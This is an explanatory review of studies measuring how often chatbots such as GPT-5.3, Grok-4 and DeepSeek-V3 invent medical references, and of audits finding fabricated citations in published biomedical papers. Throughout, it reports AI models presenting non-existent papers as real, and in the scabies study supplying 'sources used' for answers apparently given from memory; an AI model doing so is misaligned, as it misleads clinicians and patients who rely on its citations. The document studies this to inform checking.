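In August 2025, three clinicians in Britain found no invented references among more than 180 from xAI's Grok 4. In March 2026, two researchers in the United States got 100 references from the same model, and half were to works that don't exist. The clinicians used patients' questions, probably with web search on, while the researchers asked for specialist papers with web search off. Differences like these account for much of the disagreement between recent studies.

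### Ten recent papers on each topic

Seifi and Seyfi (2026) ran the March test in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*. They gave ten topics in neurocritical care, the intensive care of people with severe brain injuries or diseases, to GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4, each in a separate chat, and asked for exactly ten peer-reviewed references from 2020 or later. The prompt told the models to answer from their training data and not to invent anything. They used the ordinary paid web versions because most clinicians use those.

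Two specialists looked up all 300 references without knowing which model had written them. They gave the same score to 286.

| Model (100 references each) | Correct | Minor error | Major error | Does not exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 31 | 25 | 17 | 27 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77 | 13 | 2 | 8 |
| Grok-4 | 27 | 7 | 16 | 50 |
| All three | 135 | 45 | 35 | 85 |

Of the references, 55.0% had some fault and 28.3% were fabricated. A minor error is a slip in an author's name, the title, the volume or the pages. A major error is a wrong title, author, journal or year, and a reference with a wrong title can be hard to tell from an invented one. Major errors and fabrications together made up 44% of references from GPT-5.3, 10% from DeepSeek-V3 and 66% from Grok-4.

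GPT-5.3 and Grok-4 made errors about equally often. Grok-4's were more serious, though the gap between 27% and 50% was not statistically significant. The ten references in one chat tend to be good or bad together, so the test has closer to 30 independent observations than 300. DeepSeek-V3's lead over both was statistically significant. DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and kept the name for later versions, and Seifi and Seyfi don't say which version they used.

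### Why some topics went worse

The table shows how many of the ten references on each topic did not exist.

| Topic | GPT-5.3 | DeepSeek-V3 | Grok-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring the brain with several instruments | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| Delayed brain damage after a burst aneurysm | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| Seizures that continue despite anaesthesia | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| Predicting recovery after cardiac arrest | 3 | 1 | 7 |
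| High pressure in the skull that resists treatment | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Concentrated solutions to reduce brain swelling | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Controlling body temperature | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Reversing blood thinners in brain haemorrhage | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Large strokes with dangerous swelling | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Blood pressure in brain haemorrhage | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Seifi and Seyfi suggest that models invent fewer references on topics with large, well-known trials. Several such trials have studied blood pressure in brain haemorrhage, but there is no large randomised trial of brain monitoring, and the literature on it uses several names for the same measurements. This suggestion fits the earlier evidence that models do better on often-cited papers.

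But the pattern isn't consistent. Temperature control has a trial with nearly 1,900 patients, yet it was one of DeepSeek-V3's two worst topics. Grok-4 got every reference right on pressure in the skull, where GPT-5.3 invented seven. Seifi and Seyfi think Grok-4's results may vary a lot from chat to chat. Grok-4 may also have searched the web in the chat about skull pressure, despite the setting. They ran each topic only once per model, so there is no way to tell, and they describe the topic results as exploratory.

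The fixed quota probably raised the rates. A model that could correctly cite only six recent papers on a topic still had to supply ten, and its training data contained no papers published after training ended. In Zhao and colleagues' test, limiting the publication years eliminated nearly all of GPT-4o's matches with real records. The 28.3% figure is therefore a reasonable guide to what happens when a doctor asks for ten recent papers in a narrow specialty with search off, but it is likely too high for someone who asks for one or two well-known studies.

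### A missing identifier as a warning sign

GPT-5.3 and Grok-4 often left out the DOI and PMID. Over the whole test, 54.1% of fabricated references had no identifier, compared with 26.0% of the other references. Seifi and Seyfi read this as a partial sign that these two models were less confident when they invented references.

Splitting the figures by model makes the sign look weaker:

| Model | Fabricated references without an identifier | Other references without an identifier |
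|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 16 of 27 (59%) | 26 of 73 (36%) |
| Grok-4 | 30 of 50 (60%) | 24 of 50 (48%) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0 of 8 | 6 of 92 (7%) |

Much of the overall gap exists because DeepSeek-V3 rarely invented references and nearly always gave an identifier. The difference within Grok-4's references is small enough to be due to chance. The difference is larger for GPT-5.3, but a reader who discarded every reference without an identifier would lose 26 real works and keep 11 invented ones.

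Of the 85 fabricated references, 36 had a wrong or broken identifier and three had one that the researchers coded as correct. That coding is odd, because a correct identifier was supposed to lead to a paper with the same title and authors, and no such paper exists for a fabricated reference. Perhaps those three identifiers led to other real papers, which Seifi and Seyfi call the most dangerous case.

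### Nine chatbots and six surgical questions

Sidhu, Selvamogan and Boddy (2026) describe the British test in *Trust, truth and transparency*. On 20 August 2025, they asked nine chatbots six questions that a surgical patient might have, such as what the risks of gallbladder removal are. They asked each question once as it stood and once with "Please provide references" added, and collected 1,249 references.

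| Chatbot | References per answer, unprompted | References per answer, on request | Hallucinated, on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 0 | 12.3 | 1.9% |
| ChatGPT-5 Think | 10.7 | 14.3 | 0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 | 4.2 | 10% |
| DeepSeek DeepThink | 0 | 4.7 | 25.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.3 | 11.0 | 0% |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 4.8 | 33.6% |
| Grok 4 | 15.2 | 15.3 | 0% |
| Perplexity Research | 31.0 | 46.0 | 0% |
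| Perplexity Search | 9.3 | 17.7 | 0% |

The five chatbots that gave references without being asked hallucinated none of them, while the four that gave references only on request all hallucinated some. The most likely reason is that the first group searched the web. Sidhu and colleagues don't report the search settings, but Perplexity is a search product, and Gemini's citations linked to specific passages on web pages. ChatGPT-5 may have searched when asked for references, which would explain its near-zero hallucination rate.

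Sidhu and colleagues counted a reference as hallucinated if it was fabricated or irrelevant. A rate of zero is therefore more impressive, since the raters found no irrelevant references either. But the high rates are harder to interpret, because some of the references behind Grok 3's 34% may be real pages on the wrong subject. Others were certainly invented, since the researchers describe made-up articles and false web addresses at institutions such as the Mayo Clinic. Grok 3's rate is also based on only about 29 references, and DeepSeek DeepThink's on 28.

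Real references were not always good ones. Clinicians rated the quality of ChatGPT-5's references lowest, at an average of 2.39 out of 5, while Grok 3's real references averaged 4.28. More than half of ChatGPT-5's references came from health portals, news sites and blogs, and it cited Wikipedia 11 times in six answers. The clinicians didn't check whether each source supported the sentence it accompanied, and in search-enabled answers the sources often don't.

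### Asking for the sources afterwards

People often get an answer first and ask for its sources later. In December 2025, Uçar, Bostan and colleagues imitated this by asking ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek 20 questions from the website Quora, then requesting full citations of "the specific external references used" (*Can Artificial Intelligence Support Patient Education in Scabies?*, 2026).

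A chatbot that has answered from memory would be honest to reply that it used no references. Claude gave no references for ten of the questions and DeepSeek gave none for three, though the researchers don't say what the chatbots wrote instead. ChatGPT-5.2 gave references every time, and none was hallucinated, even under a rule that also counts a real paper as hallucinated if two of its title, first author and year are wrong. Two of DeepSeek's answers had hallucinated references, which made up 16.7% of the list in one and 20.0% in the other. In Claude's answers, the hallucinated share of references ranged from 0% to 25%.

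When the researchers ranked the three chatbots on each question, Claude had the highest average rank for hallucination, at 2.67 out of 3, against 1.72 for DeepSeek. The paper's abstract nevertheless singles out DeepSeek for its hallucination rate. The ranking covers only the nine questions for which all three chatbots gave references, so it leaves out the questions on which Claude gave none.

Differences in the tests may explain why ChatGPT-5.2 invented no references while GPT-5.3, three months later, invented 27%. ChatGPT-5.2 was asked about scabies, a common disease, and could choose how many references to give and cite work from any year. The researchers also left the website's settings unchanged, so it may have searched the web.

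The same team did not enable web search in a second study that week, *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2* (Uçar, Bostan and colleagues, 2026). They used the same follow-up request for 20 questions about rosacea, a skin disease that reddens the face. ChatGPT-5.2 gave 152 references, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave 103 and Claude gave 43. The models' hallucination rates varied. This time the team counted a reference as hallucinated only if no matching publication existed, and classed wrong details as inaccuracies. Rates from the two studies therefore can't be combined, although the same person checked the references in both.

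### Librarians compare chatbots with PubMed

Ettien, Downing and colleagues (2026) ran the tests for *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* in August and September 2024, so the models are much older than the October 2026 publication date suggests. Thirteen librarians took part, and several tested each tool, usually in its free version. They asked for articles on a way of checking that patients understand their instructions when they leave hospital, and on special diets for people with too few white blood cells. They then asked up to three times for "additional" articles.

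The last column shows how many different citations a user would have to look through for each real, relevant one.

| Tool | Invented, all citations | Invented, repeats removed | Citations per relevant work |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 125 of 177 (71%) | 125 of 154 (81%) | 6.2 |
| Copilot | 84 of 202 (42%) | 72 of 99 (73%) | 4.7 |
| Gemini | 97 of 153 (63%) | 63 of 88 (72%) | 3.7 |
| Claude | 37 of 138 (27%) | 31 of 78 (40%) | 1.8 |
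| Perplexity | 10 of 334 (3%) | 3 of 46 (7%) | 1.1 |
| OpenEvidence | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| PubMed | 0 | 0 | 3.3 |

Ettien and colleagues say that removing repeated references changes the numbers slightly, but it raises Copilot's rate of invented references from 42% to 73%, because Copilot kept returning the same 27 real works while most of its invented ones were new each time. The 42% figure is closer to what one user sees in a single answer, while 73% is the better guide for someone who combines several answers into one reading list.

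PubMed's results were all real, but only 41 of its 134 articles were relevant, partly because the librarians deliberately used simple searches. By the measure in the last column, PubMed did worse than Claude or Perplexity and only slightly better than Gemini. This somewhat understates PubMed's usefulness, because readers can dismiss an irrelevant article from its title faster than they can rule out an invented one that looks relevant. Two PubMed searches also found about as many relevant articles as 44 requests to Perplexity.

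Repeated requests for citations didn't make invented ones noticeably more common. In the first round on hospital discharge, 20 of ChatGPT's 23 citations were invented, and later rounds were similar. This is some evidence against the idea that models start inventing citations only when they run out of real papers. It doesn't settle the question, because each reply had only about five citations and nobody asked for a long list at once.

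The request about diets specified "real" articles. The five tools that invented any citations invented 31% of those they gave in reply to that request, and 38% of those they gave in reply to the other. The word "real" may have lowered the rate, but the subject or the request for a particular citation style may also have done so.

### Does an invented reference matter as much as an invented treatment?

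Many hallucination rates count a false page number the same as a false treatment, which Allaf and Ozcan argue makes them a poor guide to safety. In their orthodontic test in May and June 2026, 449 of the 500 answers (89.8%) contained a hallucination by the usual broad definition, but only 65 (13.0%) contained an error that could change a patient's treatment.

Failed lookups account for some of the 89.8%. The software searched for citations in PubMed and in CrossRef, a large registry of DOIs, but many of these requests failed, and the broad definition counts a citation as hallucinated if it couldn't be checked. Leaving those citations out lowers the share of answers with a hallucination to 74.2%. The researchers also checked by hand 143 DOIs from answers in which the software had verified nothing, and none existed.

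The fourth column below is calculated from the two before it. It assumes that the unchecked citations were much like the rest.

| Model | Citations not found | Citations never checked | Not found, as a share of those checked | Answers with a hallucination, strict definition | Answers with a clinically important error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.8% | 23.8% | 21% | 50% | 10% |
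| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.3% | 43.2% | 41% | 64% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23.1% | 33.1% | 35% | 79% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 32.0% | 30.6% | 46% | 78% | 13% |
| Llama 3.3 | 48.9% | 28.9% | 69% | 100% | 16% |

The models are far apart on hallucinations and close together on important errors. One reason is that a model that cites more has more chances to get a citation wrong. If each citation has a probability p of being unfindable, an answer with n citations contains at least one with probability

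1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Claude gave about three citations per answer. With a 15.8% chance that each was faulty, about 40% of its answers would contain a faulty citation. Llama gave about 11 per answer, so about 85% of its answers would have contained a faulty citation even if its citations had been as good as Claude's. Because the rate per answer partly reflects how many citations a model gives, it isn't a good basis for deciding which model a hospital buys.

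The claim that few of these errors matter clinically is less well supported. Allaf and Ozcan themselves decided which kinds of error were important, and no outside clinician rated the answers. They put invented citations and false attributions in the lowest category, whatever the model used them to support. Eight questions concerned made-up papers, people or trials, and none of the 40 answers to them counted as clinically important. But a dentist who believes an invented trial proved that a treatment works may well use it.

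They tried several other definitions, and the broadest reduced the gap between the two rates from about sevenfold to about twofold. They also accept that an invented citation leaves readers without a way to check the advice. Their argument is a convincing reason to report severity separately, but it doesn't show that fabricated references are harmless.

### Rates that measure something else

An audit widely reported in April 2026 found that chatbots gave problematic answers about half the time. Nicholas Tiller and colleagues put 50 questions to each of five chatbots in February 2025 and published the results in *BMJ Open*. HealthDay's *Chatbots Do Not Perform Well for Misinformation-Prone Health Topics* (2026) reports that 49.6% of the answers (about 124 of 250) were problematic, 30% somewhat and 19.6% (about 49) highly.

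These figures describe the content of the answers, including claims about vaccines and stem cells. The researchers also asked for scientific references and gave them a median score of 40%. An incomplete reference to a real paper can also lose marks, so this score doesn't mean that 60% of the references were invented.

The audit is weak evidence about chatbots in 2026. PsyPost's *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* lists the versions tested, including Grok 2 and the November 2022 version of ChatGPT 3.5, which was already more than two years old at the time. Patient Safety Learning's *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (2026) describes the questions as designed to strain the models, so the audit's figure of half is probably too high for everyday questions, even for those versions.

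Newer models did better in *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, a study of chatbot answers about a wrist injury. Eight of the 44 answers contained an inaccurate or misleading statement: four from Copilot, four from Gemini 3.5 Flash, and none from ChatGPT 5.5 or Perplexity. But each chatbot gave only 11 answers, and one with a true error rate of 20% would make no errors in 11 answers about one time in 12. The count also includes clinical statements, so it can't be compared with a rate of invented references.

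Low published hallucination rates also need careful interpretation, because they can measure a different task. Ettien and colleagues note that GPT-4o mini, the model behind most of their ChatGPT results, had a hallucination rate of 1.7% on a public leaderboard run by the company Vectara. In their own test, 81% of ChatGPT's unique citations were invented. The leaderboard tests how accurately a model summarises a document it has been given, and a model can do that very well but still be unable to produce a reading list from memory.

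### Which rates can be compared

The table gives the rates for references only. "Not stated" means that the researchers didn't report the search setting.

| Study | Tested | Model | Search | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allaf and Ozcan | May–June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Off | Not found in PubMed or CrossRef | 15.8% |
| | | DeepSeek-V3 | Off | Same | 23.1% |
| | | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Off | Same | 23.3% |
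| | | GPT-4o | Off | Same | 32.0% |
| | | Llama 3.3 | Off | Same | 48.9% |
| Seifi and Seyfi | March 2026 | DeepSeek-V3 | Off | Work does not exist | 8% |
| | | GPT-5.3 | Off | Same | 27% |
| | | Grok-4 | Off | Same | 50% |
| Uçar and colleagues (scabies) | December 2025 | ChatGPT-5.2 | Not stated | Does not exist, or two of three details wrong | 0% |
| | | DeepSeek | Not stated | Same | Up to 20.0% per answer |
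| | | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not stated | Same | Up to 25% per answer |
| Sidhu and colleagues | August 2025 | ChatGPT-5 Think, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4, two Perplexity modes | Not stated, probably on | Fabricated or irrelevant | 0% |
| | | ChatGPT-5 | Not stated | Same | 1.9% |
| | | DeepSeek R1 | Not stated | Same | 10% |
| | | DeepSeek DeepThink | Not stated | Same | 25.0% |
| | | Grok 3 | Not stated | Same | 34% |
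| *BMJ Open* audit | February 2025 | Five chatbots | Not stated | Score for references | Median 40%, not a share invented |
| Ettien and colleagues | August–September 2024 | OpenEvidence | Not stated | No matching source, repeats removed | 0% |
| | | Perplexity | Not stated | Same | 7% |
| | | Claude | Not stated | Same | 40% |
| | | Gemini | Not stated | Same | 72% |
| | | Copilot | Not stated | Same | 73% |
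| | | ChatGPT | Not stated | Same | 81% |

Comparisons between models are most reliable within a single study, where the models had the same task and the same checkers. For example, DeepSeek-V3 did better than GPT-5.3 at listing recent papers on neurocritical care, but it's much less certain that it would do better on another task. Its measured rate of invented references was 8% in one memory-only test and 23.1% in another. In the second test, nearly half of the questions contained something made up, and a real work counted against the model if it was missing from both databases.

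The table can't show a trend over time. In 2023, GPT-4 invented 18% of its citations in Walters and Wilder's test. GPT-5.3 invented 27%, but this doesn't mean OpenAI's models have got worse, because the older model could cite books and papers from any year. For the same reason, the fall from 81% in 2024 to 0% in 2025 doesn't measure how much ChatGPT improved. Measuring that would require giving the old requests to the new model with the same search setting.

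The best way to measure the effect of search is to give one model the same questions with search on and then off. Wu and colleagues did this with GPT-4, and far more of its links worked with search on. No study in the table did the same. The closest comparison is between two tests of Grok 4, which invented none of about 183 references in August 2025 and 50 of 100 in March 2026. The subject, the quota and the date also changed, so not all of the difference can be attributed to search. But in Sidhu and colleagues' test, the chatbots that cited sources unprompted were also the ones that invented none, and in Ettien and colleagues' test, the two tools with the lowest rates, Perplexity and OpenEvidence, are both built around finding sources. Search is probably a large part of the reason.

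## 2023 to 2026: invented references in journals and official reports, and whether readers notice

Maxim Topaz, a health researcher at Columbia University who has studied AI for 15 years, used an AI app to polish one of his papers, and the app inserted a reference to a study that doesn't exist. According to CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*, the reference passed several layers of peer review before an editor noticed it.

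How often chatbots invent references doesn't show how often invented references appear in papers, because authors may remove them before submitting. Two groups, one led by Topaz, have therefore looked for invented references in the papers themselves.

### Counting references that match nothing

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers dated from January 2020 to August 2025. (This is a different Zhao from the one whose experiment limited references to certain publication years.) The papers came from arXiv (physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences), which hold mainly preprints, and from a random tenth of PubMed Central, a free archive of published biomedical papers.

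Their software searched two large databases for the titles and found 95.1% of them. A language model then removed items that weren't academic works and corrected badly extracted titles, which left 1.54% without a match. A Google Scholar search found some of those, and the researchers call the rest "unmatched".

An unmatched reference isn't necessarily invented, because databases are incomplete and titles can contain mistakes. Unmatched references existed at a fairly steady rate long before ChatGPT, so the researchers treated that rate as ordinary error and only the rise above it as invention:

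excess rate in a month = unmatched rate in that month − unmatched rate in November 2022

They also adjusted for changes in which journals people cited. By August 2025, the excess had reached 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, or about one in 370. It was 0.21% in bioRxiv, 0.39% in arXiv and 1.91% in SSRN.

Multiplying the excess rate by the number of references gives an estimate of 8,140 invented references in PubMed Central for August 2025. For all of 2025, the estimate is 146,932 across the four collections. That total is less exact than it looks, because the data ended in August and the researchers projected the last four months from a growth curve.

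The timing suggests that language models are the main cause, although the steepest rise began only in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Scientific fields whose abstracts read more like AI writing also had more unmatched references (correlation 0.44).

### Why the excess can't convict a single reference

Suppose that 0.10% of references were unmatched before ChatGPT (a made-up figure) and that the excess is now 0.27%. Of every 10,000 references, 37 will be unmatched. About 27 of those are invented and ten are ordinary errors, but the method doesn't show which are which. The chance that any one of them is invented is

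excess / (excess + baseline) = 0.27 / 0.37 ≈ 73%

An editor who accused all 37 authors would be wrong about ten of them.

*GhostCite* (2026) shows that an automated search can flag many references that are not faulty. Its software checked 2.2 million citations from AI and computer security conferences and failed to match 2,530. Research assistants then spent about a month searching for these by hand. They found that 1,301 were real academic works and 490 were websites or other non-academic sources. Only the remaining 739 were faulty, and some of those were real papers cited with wrong details.

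Zhao and colleagues' *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild* describes a similar check. Eight students searched for 100 unmatched references from each collection, and the share that didn't exist broadly matched the method's prediction. This supports the totals, even though the method can't identify individual fakes.

The totals may well be too low. The researchers checked only titles, so they would miss an invented reference with a real title, and they excluded the 18.2% of references that had no title. They also accepted any title that appeared in at least three Google Scholar records, so they would count an invented title as real if enough authors had copied it.

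### How many survive peer review

Zhao and colleagues checked whether journals remove invented references by finding the published versions, in PubMed Central, of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references. They estimate that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions.

The 85.3% figure covers only papers that a journal accepted. Of the 9,245 bioRxiv preprints with an unmatched reference, more than half had not appeared in a journal by December 2025. Some were probably still under review, but reviewers may have rejected others, perhaps partly because of their references. The figure therefore shows how often authors, reviewers and editors leave a reference list unfixed in a paper that gets published, which differs slightly from how often peer review fails.

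High-impact journals offer only limited protection against invented references. The rate was lowest in the top tenth of journals by citation impact and highest in the bottom tenth, with no clear trend in between.

### The Lancet audit

Topaz's team published its audit as a letter in *The Lancet* on 7 May 2026. CIDRAP, a research centre at the University of Minnesota, describes the method in *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026). The team collected about 126 million references from 2.5 million papers in the open-access part of PubMed Central, all published between January 2023 and February 2026. It could check the 97.1 million references that had an identifier.

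For each reference, the software fetched the record for the identifier and compared the two. If they differed in more than formatting, it searched for the title in PubMed, Google Scholar and two other databases. A reference counted as fabricated if its title appeared nowhere, and as an error if the title appeared under another identifier.

The team found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. It put the system's precision at 91%, so perhaps 360 of those are false alarms.

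| Period | Papers with at least one fabricated reference | Fabricated references per 10,000 papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | About 4 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 51.3 (last quarter) |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 | 56.9 |

The share of papers with fabricated references rose about tenfold between 2023 and early 2026. The twelvefold rise that news reports often cite is in the number of fabricated references, shown in the last column.

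Of these papers, 91% had only one or two fabricated references. In the worst example CIDRAP describes, a 2025 paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references checked were fabricated. All 18 were tailored to the paper's narrow topic and attributed to real urologists. Review articles had a fabrication rate 57% higher than other papers, which is worrying because doctors rely on reviews instead of reading every study.

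Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) says that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers by the time of the audit, which means they had acted on about 45. CBS News reported that publishers had corrected or retracted none, which seems slightly overstated.

Practical Neurology notes that the audit team estimated how many of its flagged references were really fabricated, but not how many fabricated references it missed. The team also could not tell whether a fake came from a chatbot, deliberate misconduct or a paper mill (a business that sells fraudulent manuscripts). Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews, told Retraction Watch that the letter gave too few details of its AI-assisted method.

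### Why the two audits are twentyfold apart

The Lancet figure equals 0.004% of checked references, compared with 0.27% in Zhao and colleagues' study. Timing explains part of the gap, because the Lancet figure averages three years and Zhao and colleagues' figure is for August 2025. For the last quarter of 2025, the Lancet audit reported 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. At about 39 checked references per paper, that is roughly 0.013%, still about a twentieth of 0.27%.

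Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the identifiers. The Lancet audit could include an invented reference only if it carried another paper's PMID. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) suggests that publishers' software adds most PMIDs by searching for a similar title. If so, the audit could catch only invented references that the software had matched to a real paper.

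The Lancet team left out about 28.5 million references, or 23% of the total. For both audits to be right, a little over 1% of these would have to be invented by late 2025. That seems plausible, especially because chatbots often leave identifiers off the references they invent.

Topaz's team counted a reference only after looking for it individually, whereas Zhao and colleagues' excess includes anything that made references harder to match after 2022. For example, databases may not yet have indexed some of the newest papers. The hand check suggests that such effects are small, so the Lancet count is best read as a minimum, and 0.27% is probably closer to the real scale in biomedicine.

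### Official reports

Neither audit covers government reports, which can affect health policy without passing through a journal. In May 2025, the US government released a report on children's health that contained fake citations. *Science* covered the response under the headline "Trump officials downplay fake citations in high-profile report on children's health". Zhao and colleagues list the case among examples of invented content in official documents. Later that year, Retraction Watch reported that a World Bank paper on obesity trends had at least 14 fake references.

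Zhao and colleagues expect the problem to be worse in government reports, legal filings and clinical notes than in science, because nobody indexes the claims in them. This is a reasonable guess, but they didn't measure it. Officials could at least check the academic references in a report the same way as those in a journal.

### Who checks a reference list?

Papers in Zhao and colleagues' PubMed Central sample cite about 51 works on average. A reviewer who spent two minutes looking up each one would need more than an hour and a half, not counting the time to read them.

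Few reviewers seem to check references thoroughly. In *GhostCite*'s survey of 94 researchers, 41.5% said they copy ready-made reference entries without checking them. Of the 30 who answered as reviewers, 76.7% said they didn't check references thoroughly and 80% said they had never suspected a fake one. The sample was small and recruited through social media and emails to people connected with computing conferences, so medical reviewers may behave differently. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026), which combines 12 interviews with a survey of 203 computing researchers, also found that reviewers check citations selectively.

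Selective checking makes sense if reviewers choose the citations that matter most. But a fake reference for a minor background point will then usually go unnoticed, and it can mislead a later author who needs that point.

Experienced readers can't rely on invented references looking wrong, either. The authors named in them are less likely to be real people than those named in genuine references. But when Zhao and colleagues could link the names to real researchers, those researchers had 68.8% more publications than those named in comparable genuine references. A reviewer who recognises a famous name may trust the reference more, although the name is weak evidence that the paper exists.

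The reference managers EndNote, Zotero and Mendeley have no built-in way to verify that a reference is authentic, according to *Comparison of reference management software with new artificial intelligence-based tools* (Jin, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The review partly promotes a rival product, CiteWell, which checks references against PubMed.

Patients are less able than reviewers to spot invented references, since most don't know the literature and have no editor to catch what they miss. Experiments with patients and doctors, rather than surveys of computer scientists, are needed to show how often patients click on a chatbot's links, whether a list of irrelevant links makes them trust the answer more, and how well either group distinguishes wrong medical answers from right ones.

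Danry and colleagues (2025), cited by Zhao and colleagues, found that deceptive explanations from language models changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest explanations did. This suggests that a convincing justification can mislead people, but the experiment tested explanations, not references.

### Can software do the checking?

Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tried five free checking tools on 104 references from three documents. They had already checked the references by hand and found 33 faulty and 71 sound.

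| Tool | Faulty references caught, out of 33 | Sound references wrongly flagged, out of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

RefChecker missed only one faulty reference but flagged half of the sound ones. Nearly a third of the references in this test were faulty, whereas invented references are rare in journals. At Zhao and colleagues' rate for PubMed Central, 10,000 references would include 27 invented ones. A tool with RefChecker's results would catch 26 of them and also flag about 5,000 real references, so an editor would have to check nearly 200 flagged references for each fake found.

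Three documents are too few to predict the false alarm rate in medical journals, and a less demanding check can have a much lower rate. The GhostCite software flagged only references whose titles didn't match anything, which was about one in 900. Around 70% of the flagged references were not faulty, but a journal could check so few by hand.

Chatbots appear too unreliable to check references. GhostCite tested 13 models with web search on 100 references, half of them valid. On average, the models judged 38% correctly, below the 50% expected from random guessing. The best, Baidu's ERNIE, reached 56% by rejecting almost everything, including 44 of the 50 valid references.

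Some publishers have begun to act on invented references. Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it returns papers with suspect references to their authors and usually rejects papers if more than a small proportion of their references are suspect. PLOS said it was exploring screening across all its journals. Five other large publishers didn't reply before the story ran. Badalova and Mayr report that final checks at ACL 2026, a conference on language technology, found references to non-existent works in more than 100 papers that reviewers had already accepted.

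arXiv has chosen to punish authors. Aaron Tay, who heads data services at Singapore Management University's library, describes a one-year ban for anyone whose paper contains clear evidence of unchecked AI output, including invented references. After the ban, a journal or conference with peer review must accept the author's papers before arXiv will take them. The chair of arXiv's computer science section announced the rule in a series of posts on X.

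### From an invented reference to a patient's treatment

Topaz warns that doctors could base treatment on studies that never existed. Several steps have to happen first, and the evidence is much better for the early ones than for the later ones.

| Step | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An author includes an invented reference | Observed | Topaz's own manuscript |
| A journal publishes it | Observed | 2,810 papers in the Lancet audit |
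| Other papers and systematic reviews repeat it | Reported, without a count | Topaz, quoted by Columbia Nursing |
| A clinical guideline relies on it | Reported from unfinished work | Topaz, in interviews |
| A doctor treats a patient differently because of it | Feared | No case in the reports on either audit |
| Google Scholar lists the invented work | Observed | Zhao and colleagues |
| An AI search tool retrieves it as a real source | Feared | Tay |
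| A later model learns it in training | Feared | Zhao and colleagues |

Fake references matter most for patients if they reach clinical guidelines. Topaz predicted to CBS News that they "will end up in those guidelines". He has also said that his team's further analysis is finding them there, but it isn't clear how many there are or whether any recommendation depends on one. A guideline panel that reads the studies it cites should notice when one can't be found. The greater danger may be a panel that relies on a published review without reading the studies behind it.

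Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of works that Google Scholar lists only because other papers cite them, with no sign of the works themselves. One paper's reference list can be enough to create such an entry, so the growth doesn't show that authors are copying fakes from each other. But someone who looks up an invented title may find an entry for it and conclude that the paper exists.

AI search tools made for researchers could be misled in the same way. Tay explains that these tools can use ordinary code to confirm that every cited work came from the search results. This stops a model from inventing a reference while it writes, but doesn't catch a fake that is already in the index. Tay checked 100 references from two of these tools, Consensus and Undermind, and found that none was invented. Chatbots can repeat planted text, as they did with the invented eye disease, but in that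 case there were real web pages for them to find.

### Correction, retraction or misconduct

In a commentary published with the Lancet audit, two former medical journal editors, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, argue that journals should retract any paper with a hallucinated reference. They say that authors are responsible for everything in a paper, and that retractions might make others check more carefully. Topaz would retract a paper if the fake references were central to its conclusions, but he told Retraction Watch that a correction may be more proportionate for one or two incidental ones. A correction seems right for a sound clinical trial with a fake reference in its introduction, since retracting the trial would remove real evidence.

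Resnik and Hosseini think that unchecked invented references can amount to research misconduct when a paper uses references as data. For example, a review of a drug's side effects might report that five of 100 articles mention a particular reaction, when those five articles don't exist. The author would then have made up part of the result, much as if a laboratory scientist had made up five measurements.

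US rules allow a finding of misconduct against an author who acted recklessly, even without intent to deceive. The US Public Health Service defines recklessness as indifference to a known risk of fabrication. Resnik and Hosseini argue that chatbots are now so well known to invent references that publishing their output unchecked meets this standard. They acknowledge that institutions have based findings on recklessness alone in only a few cases.

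Resnik and Hosseini also answer two objections. One is that the people who wrote the rules over 20 years ago weren't thinking of citations. Resnik and Hosseini reply that they are applying the existing definition to a new situation, not changing it. The other is that universities would receive more accusations than they could handle. Resnik and Hosseini reply that their argument covers only references that serve as data, and that they aren't asking anyone to search old papers for violations.

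The narrow scope makes the argument easier to defend but limits it to few papers. Resnik and Hosseini themselves say that a careful author of a systematic review takes references from databases, not from a chatbot. Hosseini also thinks that inaccurate, biased or incomplete AI-generated citations matter more than wholly invented ones and are much harder to detect.

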